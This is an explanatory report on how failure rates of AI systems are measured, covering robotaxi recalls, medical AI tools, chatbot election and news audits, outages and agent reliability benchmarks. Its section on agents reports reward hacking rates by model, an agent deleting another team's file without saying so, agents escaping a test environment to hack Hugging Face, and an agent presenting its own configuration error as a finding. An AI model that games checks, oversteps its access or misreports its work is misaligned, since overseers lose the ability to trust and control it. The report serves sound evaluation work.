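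Five human drivers passed the same bus that morning. Austin now records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Waymo's 23 are a tiny share of that total, but no one has published how often Waymo's cars and other cars encountered a stopped bus, so their failure rates can't be compared.

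The robotaxi failures share a common cause, whereas a person who misreads a stop arm doesn't make 3,000 other drivers misread it too. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* reported that on 19 April 2026, five Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones, as another had done eight days earlier. On 18 May, seven more drove into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) reported that the software was either failing to recognise the construction zone or giving priority to avoiding other hazards.

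Waymo suspended all freeway driving the next day and recalled 3,871 cars. It began updating them on 16 June and returned to the freeways on 25 June, according to the recall notice *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because three had entered construction zones and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic.

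Days later Waymo issued two more recalls, one for driving in closed freeway lanes and one for failing to stay stopped when police direct traffic by hand. They cover all 4,488 of its driverless cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault and was still developing a fix for it.

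A company can also respond by narrowing the operating conditions. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road and slowed down but kept going. Waymo then restricted driving at times and places with a risk of flooding. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 cars, lists this restriction as an interim remedy.

These faults are consistent with the low crash rates. The crash rates cover only surface streets, so they exclude the freeway faults, and the recalls mostly concern dangerous driving that had not yet hurt anyone. A city deciding whether to admit robotaxis needs both the crash rate and a list of faults with the number of cars that shared each one.

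### A sepsis alarm that missed two thirds of cases

Hospitals keep a record of every patient, whether or not an AI tool raised an alarm, so they can find the cases that the tool missed. The best-known example involves a model sold by Epic, a US company that also supplies many hospitals with patient-record software. The model estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

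In a 2021 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The model scored a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported and the 50% expected from guessing. At the threshold they studied, it flagged 18% of all stays, and about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. It missed 67% of the 2,552 stays with sepsis.

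The study covered a single health system, and Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before they use it. In 2022 the company revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. In 2024 Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, reported in *NEJM AI* that the original version did about as well as chance when they excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis. Much of its apparent accuracy had come from signs that doctors were already treating the patient.

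### Recalls and reports of harm

Few AI tools are tested like that once they are in use. For the rest, the evidence comes mostly from the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) lists of recalls and reported harm. Lee and colleagues, in *JAMA Health Forum* (2025), examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them (6%) were recalled, 182 times in total, most often because of wrong diagnoses or measurements. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

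Babic and colleagues, in *npj Digital Medicine* (2025), found 943 reports of malfunction or harm for roughly 820 AI devices between 2010 and 2023. Two products accounted for the great majority of the reports. That could mean that the other devices rarely fail, that few people use them, or that nobody checks them or connects a missed tumour with the software that read the scan. The reports also don't record how many patients each device assessed.

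Dolin and colleagues cite a figure of only 9% for the share of AI health tools with a surveillance plan, which makes the last possibility more likely. The figure matches a 2024 review of the FDA's public documents on 692 devices. A company can monitor its device without mentioning it in those documents, so 9% may understate how many do. Dolin and colleagues also warn that even with monitoring, an average can hide a decline among one group of patients.

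### Eye screening in Thailand and India

Beede and colleagues (2020) watched nurses in 11 Thai clinics use Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. In laboratory tests the system had performed about as well as specialists, but in the clinics it rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms that were not dark enough. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if their eyes looked healthy to the nurse. Slow internet connections caused further delays.

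Brant and colleagues (2025), in *JAMA Network Open*, studied the same line of software in India, where it had screened more than 600,000 people at 45 sites. They had experts grade the images of about 4,500 of these patients, a little under 1%. The system detected about 97% of cases of severe disease and correctly cleared about 96% of patients without it.

The two results are compatible because they measure different parts of the deployed system, both of which matter to a clinic. The Indian study shows that the software's grades remained accurate over several years of use, while the Thai study shows how many patients may never get a usable grade. The Indian study is a good model for other deployers because checking 1% of a very large number of cases gave precise estimates at a manageable cost. Google employees took part in both studies, which again raises the question of company authorship,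 but the negative findings in Thailand are some evidence that such involvement needn't produce flattering results.

### AI notes for doctors

Many doctors now use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *NEJM AI*, randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles to use one of two such products or to work as usual. One product cut the time spent on each note by about 10% relative to the control group, and the other made no clear difference. Doctors reported that the drafts "occasionally" contained clinically significant errors, and the researchers recorded one mild safety incident.

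The trial's random assignment makes it strong evidence about time, but its evidence about errors is much weaker because the doctors reported them from memory. Nobody compared a random sample of drafts with recordings of the consultations, so the trial gives no error rate. Doctors can correct an invented symptom only if they notice it, and a missing symptom is harder to notice.

### Miles, outcomes and a duty to report

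Researchers can calculate a failure rate for robotaxis because they have a unit of exposure, an outcome that others can check, and crash reports that companies are legally required to file. A crash leaves damage, and often a police record. In medicine, a later test or an expert's second reading can show whether the AI was right, and manufacturers have to report serious harm. Both fields still have gaps in their exposure data. Researchers have robotaxi mileage only because Waymo chooses to publish it, and the medical reports don't include a count of patients.

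Pan and colleagues want AI incident registries to record how many systems are in use and for how many hours or tool calls. A chatbot company already has these counts for its own product. The company usually has much more trouble learning whether an answer was right, because it doesn't find out what happens after the user closes the window.

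## Error rates measured in chatbots and AI search

Outsiders can't see users' conversations with chatbots, and companies publish few error rates for their public assistants, so researchers and journalists run audits. They write a fixed set of questions, put them to the live product, have experts mark the answers against a key, and ideally repeat the test a few months later. This gives a failure rate for the auditor's questions, which may differ from what the public asks. Companies change their products often, which is one reason *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) calls for continuous audits.

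A measured error rate depends on which questions the auditor asks, how the auditor marks the answers and how refusals are counted. It also depends on web access, because a model that can't search has to answer from training data that may be a year old. The way the auditor reaches the model affects the result too. Ordinary users open an app or a website, while many auditors use the developer interface (API), which lets software send thousands of questions. The API may lack the instructions and safeguards that a company adds to its app.

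### News questions

In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran the project with the BBC and published the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Each broadcaster asked the same 30 questions, taken from real audiences, and its journalists marked the answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and added opinion. Of 2,709 answers, 45% had at least one significant issue.

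The most common significant issue was poor sourcing (31% of answers), followed by inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%), so an answer could have a significant issue without containing a false statement. Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing, while the other three products ranged from 30% to 37%. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34%.

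Error rates depended about as much on the question as on the assistant. Excluding sourcing errors, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The questions also asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Few members of the public would do this, and it created more chances for sourcing errors. The broadcasters have an interest in the outcome because they want more control over how AI companies use their work, but they published their criteria and many of the faulty answers, so readers can judge the marking.

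Audits that test only sourcing find even higher error rates. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) cites two by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. In the first, ChatGPT's search tool confidently misidentified the source of a quotation in 146 of 200 attempts. In the second, from 2025, AI search tools cited the wrong news source 60% of the time.

The BBC had run a similar test a few months before the EBU project. Between the two rounds, the share of the BBC's answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. The second round used free consumer versions of the assistants and an adapted method, so the comparison isn't exact, but the 14-point fall is probably a real improvement. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

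### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the written answers that Google shows above its search results. The New York Times asked Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, to test them on 4,326 searches. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, 85% of the answers were correct when Google used its Gemini 2 model and 91% after it switched to Gemini 3.

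*Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a test that took its searches from SimpleQA, a public set of difficult factual questions with known answers. Oumi's software ran each search, took a screenshot of the AI overview, converted it to text and copied the passages that the overview linked to. One model then checked whether the answer was right, and a second, built by Oumi, checked whether the linked passages supported each claim.

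Of the 1,609 Gemini 3 overviews that Oumi could assess in full, 9% gave a wrong answer, 39% gave a right answer with support for every claim, and 52% gave a right answer but included at least one unsupported claim. An unsupported claim can still be true. Google's model may also have read parts of a page outside the linked passage, as Webb concedes, so the 52% may be too high. The democracy group States United, in *AI and Elections* (2026), cites two of Oumi's figures for unsupported claims as "error rates", although all of those overviews answered the question correctly.

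Only 158 searches gave usable results with both models. On these, wrong answers fell from 11% to 6%, or from about 17 to 9 or 10, which could be chance. Right answers fully supported by the linked pages fell further, from 52% to 38%. The newer overviews may therefore be right more often but harder to check, since a reader who follows the links is less likely to find the claim there.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble real searches, and prefers a checked version with about a quarter of the questions. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about three percentage points on the two sets. That largely resolves the objection about errors in the answer key, but not the one about real searches. People often search for things that are easier than SimpleQA's questions, so the error rate in everyday use could be well below 9%. Oumi's check of its own judge was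 also limited, as Webb describes a hand check of 25 accurate overviews.

### How many wrong answers a day

Google handles about 5 trillion searches a year, or 13.7 billion a day. If every search produced an AI answer and 1% of the answers were wrong, people would see 137 million wrong answers a day. If only half of all searches produced an AI answer, the figure would be 68 million.

News reports on the Oumi test give different totals for wrong answers, mainly because they assume different shares of searches show an AI answer. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, calculates 225 billion wrong answers a year from an error rate of 9%, which works only if about half of all searches show one. TechSpot gives 57 million an hour, or about 500 billion a year, which assumes that all searches do and that one answer in ten is wrong. Both apply an error rate from hard factual questions to all searches,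 including simple ones such as typing a bank's name to reach its website. The totals are useful for showing how much harm a small error rate could do, but they aren't counts of actual errors.

The number of wrong answers can also jump while the error rate stays the same. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 0.51% of US conversations on its Claude app concerned elections or voting during one week before the vote. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports a share of more than 5% on Election Day. At a constant error rate, wrong answers about elections would have been about ten times as common per thousand conversations on Election Day, when people had the least time to correct them.

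### Questions about voting

Questions about how to vote are well suited to audits because they have official answers and an error can cause someone to lose their vote. Several groups tested chatbots before the US midterm elections of November 2026.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models in June with 20 questions for each of ten states, in English and Spanish. Fifteen were ordinary voters' questions, and five contained a false or misleading claim. The researchers, from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, wrote full answers from official sources before the test and turned on web search for the models. Seven analysts marked the models' answers to the ordinary questions with help from a language model.

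In English, 12% of answers to the ordinary questions were outdated or inaccurate, and another 16% were incomplete. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave an accurate and complete answer 89% of the time, and Meta's Muse Spark 61%. Across all six models, 71% of answers were accurate and complete in English, but only 55% were in Spanish. The models handled the false claims much better, and none endorsed more than 4% of them in English.

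De la Fuente and colleagues say that 12% of answers could seriously mislead a voter. But their marking guide defines an incomplete answer as one that could lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline, and including those answers raises the figure to 29% (after rounding). They chose states with recent rule changes and lawsuits, so neither figure is an estimate for the whole country.

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a larger test of seven chatbots and AI search products. It took its questions word for word from Google's search suggestions, so they are closer to what people type. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have made a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*).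 The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Gardner reports that the project had collected 151,872 answers but doesn't say how many were graded, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reported the companies' replies. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit responded that it got comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic's objection is fair in principle, and de la Fuente and colleagues list the same limitation for five of their six models. Asking the same questions through both interfaces on the same day and publishing both sets of answers would settle it.

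Marking standards explain much of the difference between these audits and two others. States United looked for false factual claims in 402 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI search in early 2026 and found none. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on several news topics. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error and that 90% failed when Forum AI also marked them for bias and choice of sources.

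| Audit in 2026 | What counted as a failure | Share of election answers |
|---|---|---|
| States United, January and February | False factual claim | 0% |
| Gardner, October | Could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| Gardner, October | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June | Outdated, inaccurate or incomplete | 29% |
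| Forum AI, published in May | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Forum AI, published in May | Fault in accuracy, bias or sources | 90% |

Error rates also depend on the length of the task. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), The Washington Post asked six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every US county. The chatbots failed to name the congressional district 48% of the time, and ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that wasn't on the ballot. If a chatbot gets each of ten races right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, only about 60% of its guides will be free of errors.

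These audits mostly test each question once, from a blank account without the history a real user would have. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that researchers studying real voters think it is too early to draw firm conclusions about accuracy.

Few audits include a comparison group, as the robotaxi studies did with human drivers. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) does. The chatbots debunked false stories about three quarters of the time. They let fewer false stories pass unchallenged than ordinary search links did, but AI search summaries did worse than the links. A voter who switches from a chatbot to a search engine may therefore be no better informed, though one who goes to the state's election website probably will be.

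### Refusals and repeated audits

An audit can find a higher error rate simply because a chatbot declines fewer questions. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, regularly tests ten chatbots on false claims in the news. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that the chatbots repeated false claims in response to 18% of questions in August 2024 and 35% a year later. But NewsGuard's August 2025 report shows that non-responses fell from 31% to zero over the same year. Among the questions that the chatbots answered, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35%, about half the increase measured across all questions. The share of all questions answered correctly also rose, from 51% to 65%.

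Whether those chatbots got better depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer. The EBU's guide for developers lists refusing a legitimate news question as a fault, but Pan and colleagues count handing an unsupported case to a person as a success. A chatbot asked about a polling place can similarly send the voter to the official lookup page. An audit should report refusals separately so that readers can decide how to weigh them against false answers.

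In States United's audit of AI answers to election questions, 6.9% of answers from Google's AI and 8.2% of those from ChatGPT contained a factual error in autumn 2025. By early 2026 both rates were zero. During the second round, Google began to replace its written answers with a list of links, and all 79 answers that States United collected through one of its test accounts were lists of this kind. A list of links can't state a wrong deadline, so some of Google's improvement came from giving less information. ChatGPT kept writing full answers, which makes its improvement more convincing, although the second round covered three states and the first covered six. But in that round ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor.

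Older audits are a poor baseline. In January 2024, the AI Democracy Projects (2024) had about 50 experts test five models on election questions through developer interfaces. The experts rated half of the answers inaccurate, the organisers wrote in the Las Vegas Sun. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 12% from June 2026, because the models, questions, markers and marking scales were all different. Part of the fall is surely real, but nobody can say how much. The BBC, States United and Oumi provide better evidence because they repeated their own tests, and all three found fewer errors in the later round.

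### Invented citations in court filings

Court decisions document AI errors that caused harm in actual use. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. Legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about filings that contain material invented by AI. By the end of 2025, it contained more than 500 decisions.

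The database shows that lawyers and people who represent themselves keep filing documents that cite cases invented by AI, and that a warning from one court doesn't stop this in another. It can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. A rising count also doesn't show that the tools are getting worse. If the share of AI-assisted filings with an invented case halved while the number of AI-assisted filings tripled, the count would still rise by half. It would also rise if opposing lawyers checked citations more often. The database omits invented cases that nobody noticed or that a lawyer withdrew before the judge wrote a decision.

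In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues at Stanford put about 200 questions to commercial legal research tools. Depending on the tool, between 17% and 33% of answers were false or cited a source that didn't support them. The products tested were from 2024, and a lawyer who reads the cited cases will catch many of the errors before filing. To learn how often invented citations reach a court, researchers could check every citation in a random sample of all filings, without needing to know who had used AI.

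### Outages

Engineers describe outages with two averages, the time between failures and the time to repair. Uptime is the first divided by the sum of the two, so a service with frequent, short outages can have the same uptime as one with rare, long outages.

Anthropic's 99.46% uptime over 90 days is equivalent to about 11.7 hours offline, which could be one long outage or seventy outages of ten minutes each. A shop could handle a ten-minute outage by asking customers to wait, but it would need employees ready to take over if the outage lasted a whole working day.

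In *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services for Large Language Models* (2025), Chu and colleagues compared how often eight services from three companies failed and how long the failures took to fix. ChatGPT failed less often than Claude, but its failures took longer to fix. Repair can be slow even when engineers know the cause. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI's services were down or badly impaired for more than four hours. According to the company's incident report, new software for monitoring its servers had overloaded the system that controls them. Engineers identified the problem within minutes, but the overload locked them out of the controls they needed to remove the software.

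Users also respond differently to outages and wrong answers, which is another reason to report uptime and correctness separately. Suppose a service has 99.5% uptime and gives wrong answers 9% of the time. Of 1,000 questions, about 5 get no answer and about 90 get a wrong one. Users who get no answer know to look elsewhere, but most of those who get a wrong one don't. A company could also improve one figure at the expense of the other. For example, shutting down a faulty search tool for a day would improve the service's answers but lower its uptime.

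In Gardner's results, chatbots produced a refusal, an error or no answer for 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Because the audit counted these outcomes together, the companies can't tell whether most were refusals, which would be a reason to check their safeguards, or technical errors, which would be a reason to check their servers.

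## How reliable AI agents are in tests and at work

Most of the chatbot audits asked each question once, which isn't enough for testing an agent. An agent may handle nearly the same task hundreds of times a week, and its owner needs to know how consistently it succeeds. Evaluators can measure this by giving the agent each task k times and reporting all-of-k success, the share of tasks on which all k attempts succeed.

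If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, and its attempts are independent, it succeeds in all five attempts at a task 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If it always succeeds on half its tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half, its average success rate is still 90%, but it succeeds in all five attempts about 66% of the time.

| Agent with 90% average success | All five attempts succeed | At least one of five succeeds |
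|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 59% | Over 99.9% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 66% | Over 99.9% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

The last column is a fair measure for a coding agent if automatic tests can pick out the version that works. It is misleading for an agent that handles refunds, because a customer who gets a wrong answer doesn't get four more tries.

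Comparing the average with all-of-k success also shows how an agent's failures are spread across tasks. On Li and colleagues' business tasks, Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single attempts and passed all twenty attempts on 47.5% of tasks. If it had had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would have passed all twenty attempts on only about one task in 3,500. It must therefore have been dependable on nearly half the tasks and have succeeded only about 36% of the time on the rest.

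### Twelve measures of an agent

Besides repeating tasks, Rabanser and colleagues compared standards from aviation, nuclear power, car making and other industries where failures can kill, and found four recurring concerns. They turned these into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Question | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when it repeats a task? | Outcomes, kinds of action, order of actions, cost |
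| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | Calibration, discrimination, a score combining both |
| Safety | Does it keep to the rules, and how harmful are its violations? | Share of tasks without a violation, severity of violations |

Outcome consistency starts from p, the share of attempts at a task that succeed:

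outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

With five attempts at a task, an agent scores 1 if all of them succeed or all fail, 0.36 if one result differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the results split three to two. An agent that always fails gets a perfect score, because the measure is meant to be separate from accuracy. An agent that succeeds at random half the time would average 0.2, because its results sometimes agree by chance.

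The robustness score is the agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when someone rewords its instructions scores 0.9. To measure predictability, the agent is asked after each task how confident it is. The predictability score is 1 minus the average squared difference between its confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). If an agent claims 90% confidence, the squared difference is 0.01 when it succeeds and 0.81 when it fails.

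The safety score is the one applied earlier to the refund chatbot:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity in those tasks)

A deployer should ask for both the frequency and the severity of violations, because a few serious violations can give the same score as many mild ones. The overall reliability score is the average of the other three dimensions.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

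Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The first, GAIA, has 165 tasks in which an assistant has to search the web, read files or run code to find a short answer. People get more than 90% of them right. The second contains the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that were left after those with known errors were removed. The agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings, and software then compares the final database with the correct one.

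Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers then reworded the instructions in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those real users type, and changed details such as date formats and field names. They also gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault, most often a timeout or a server error.

Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. This may be because agents have a fixed set of tools on τ-bench, while on GAIA they work on the open web, where many more things can go wrong.

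Some dimensions of reliability improved more than others. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and the most common remaining violation was a wrong charge or refund. Calibration also improved, especially in Claude models. But on τ-bench, most models were about as confident on tasks they got wrong as on tasks they got right. If a shop had an employee check the cases a model was least confident about, it would catch about as many errors as if it picked the same number of cases at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better.

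Outcome consistency remained low. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action each time they attempted a task, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task.

In the project's public results, Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 13 agents with outcome scores from 0.31 to 0.77. Every score is a multiple of 1/26, so the scores seem to be the share of the 26 tasks on which all five attempts ended the same way, a simpler measure than the formula above. If so, the scores and the success rates together limit how many tasks each agent can have solved every time.

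| Success on single attempts | Tasks with five identical outcomes | Tasks solved all five times |
|---|---|---|
| 83.1% | 20 of 26 | 17 to 20 |
| 65.4% | 8 of 26 | 3 to 8 |
| 59.2% | 17 of 26 | 9 to 13 |

A shop choosing by average success would prefer the second agent to the third, even though the third succeeded on every attempt for at least nine tasks and the second did so for at most eight.

An agent can also get a high consistency score while failing most tasks. In Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, the least accurate agent listed got 20% of answers right but had the highest outcome consistency score, 0.72, evidently because it kept failing the same tasks. All-of-k success avoids this problem because an agent gets credit only for tasks it completes.

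### Weak points in the measurements

With only 26 tasks, small differences between models mean little. If the tasks were a random sample of airline requests, a score of 20 out of 26 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 89%. Repeating the same tasks would measure an agent's consistency on them more precisely, but wouldn't show how it would do on others.

The fault test was also milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. In Rabanser and colleagues' published pseudocode, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. About one fault in ten remains after three retries, so an agent would face a lasting fault in roughly 2% of its calls. This may partly explain why most models scored close to 1 on this measure. The shop would learn more by switching off its payment tool for an hour in a test copy and seeing what the chatbot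 tells customers.

The safety results depend on another model, GPT-4o, which looked for violations and graded errors from 0 to 10. Its instructions put the exposure of personal data between 6 and 8 and label that range "high", but the formula treats those scores as medium and gives them half weight. The finding that most violations were of low or moderate severity therefore results partly from the scale. A shop that regards any exposed account as a disaster would need to set its own weights.

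The researchers acknowledge two further limits. They ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and a different scaffold could change the results. They also set the models, where possible, to always choose the most likely next word, which removes a major source of variation. Deployers often don't use that setting, so agents in real use may be less consistent than those tested.

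The researchers argue that their measures could have given early warning of failures such as the Replit agent's deletion of a database. For instance, rewording the order not to delete anything would have shown whether the agent still obeyed it. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test those systems before the failures.

### Would better models make the measures redundant?

The objection that a sufficiently capable model would also be reliable is partly right, because high average accuracy guarantees high consistency. If an agent's average accuracy is a, its outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)². At 66% accuracy, consistency could be anywhere between 0.10 and 1, so measuring it is very informative. At 95% accuracy it must be at least 0.81, and at 99% at least 0.96. A separate consistency score therefore adds little for a narrow job that an agent gets right 99% of the time.

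Rabanser and colleagues expect agents to stay well short of such accuracy on realistic tasks, because researchers keep designing harder ones as models improve. Their stronger point is that accuracy on a benchmark doesn't show how an agent handles reworded requests. It also shows little about how serious the failures are. At 99% accuracy, a shop with 60,000 refund conversations would still have 600 failures, and the harm would depend greatly on whether those were short payments or opened accounts.

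A separate objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. Nobody needs variety in the outcome of a refund request, but a brainstorming tool that gives the same ten ideas every time isn't much use. The researchers accept this and advise deployers to drop the measures that don't suit their purpose.

The newest model in the study, Gemini 3.5 Flash, came out in May 2026, so the results don't cover GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Other groups have tested those two, but on narrower questions.

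### How often agents cheat

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent satisfies whatever is checking its work by taking a shortcut instead of doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

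The test puts each of 20 models through 25 scenarios, with repeated runs, and averages the share of runs in which the agent cheated.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The three Google models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a buyer can't judge a model by its developer.

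Gray Swan wrote the test scenarios and keeps them private so that developers can't train on them, which makes the comparison between models fairer. But nobody knows how often agents face the same temptations in real work, so the 4.1% average doesn't measure the share of a company's tasks on which Claude would cheat. The average also doesn't show how cheating is distributed across scenarios. An agent that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and so would one that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. A deployer could keep the first agent off that kind of task but would have to monitor the second on all its tasks.

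In July 2026, OpenAI agents trying to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers, according to InternetUA.

### Real tasks under test conditions

The research group Epoch AI tests agents on work that its employees do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Its staff mark the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

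That doesn't mean the models completed 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues say that if a person had submitted these tasks, they would have rejected every one or sent it back for revision. The requirements the models met may also have been the easier ones. Under Li and colleagues' rule that one failed check fails the whole task, the score would be zero.

GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. This error would have been hard to catch from the finished report alone.

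*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. Again, none met the standard for employees, including the two ranked highest on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A company that chose its model by benchmark would still have had to check and correct the work. However, these tests cover the work of one small organisation, whose employees both set the standard and marked the work.

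Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try "most of the time", and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step in their work. "Most of the time" isn't a failure rate, but it is good enough here because a person can see at a glance that a chart is wrong.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each AI result with the professional's, and an agent's score is the share of its results judged at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index began. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* has since reported scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. This is fast progress, but the index mostly tests capability. It measures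 how often an agent can do an unfamiliar job to a professional standard, while companies mostly give their agents jobs they have chosen and simplified.

### How companies run agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* is the best source on that choosing and simplifying. Between April and November 2025, its researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in use or in a pilot with real users. The survey reports what builders said about their own systems, not test results or records of failures.

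Of 60 respondents, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Limiting the number of steps makes sense because each one adds a chance of failure. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, all ten steps of a task succeed about 90% of the time, and all hundred steps of a longer task succeed only 37% of the time.

In 16 of the 20 case studies, engineers had laid out the sequence of work in advance. One agent that prepares requests for insurance approval must look up the patient's cover, review the medical need and identify risks, in that order. Another has read-only access to a company's computer systems and investigates faults in them, then writes a report so that an engineer can make the repair. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated copy of the system and with checks before any change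 went live.

About half of the systems (52%) serve the company's own employees. Several teams said they chose to start with employees because mistakes do less harm there and an expert is close by. Teams seldom had to sacrifice quality for speed, as 66% of respondents could accept waiting minutes or longer for a result.

These practices let companies use agents that do so poorly on all-of-k tests. As with drafted refunds, a modest success rate can be enough when someone checks the work, though the rate doesn't include the effort of checking.

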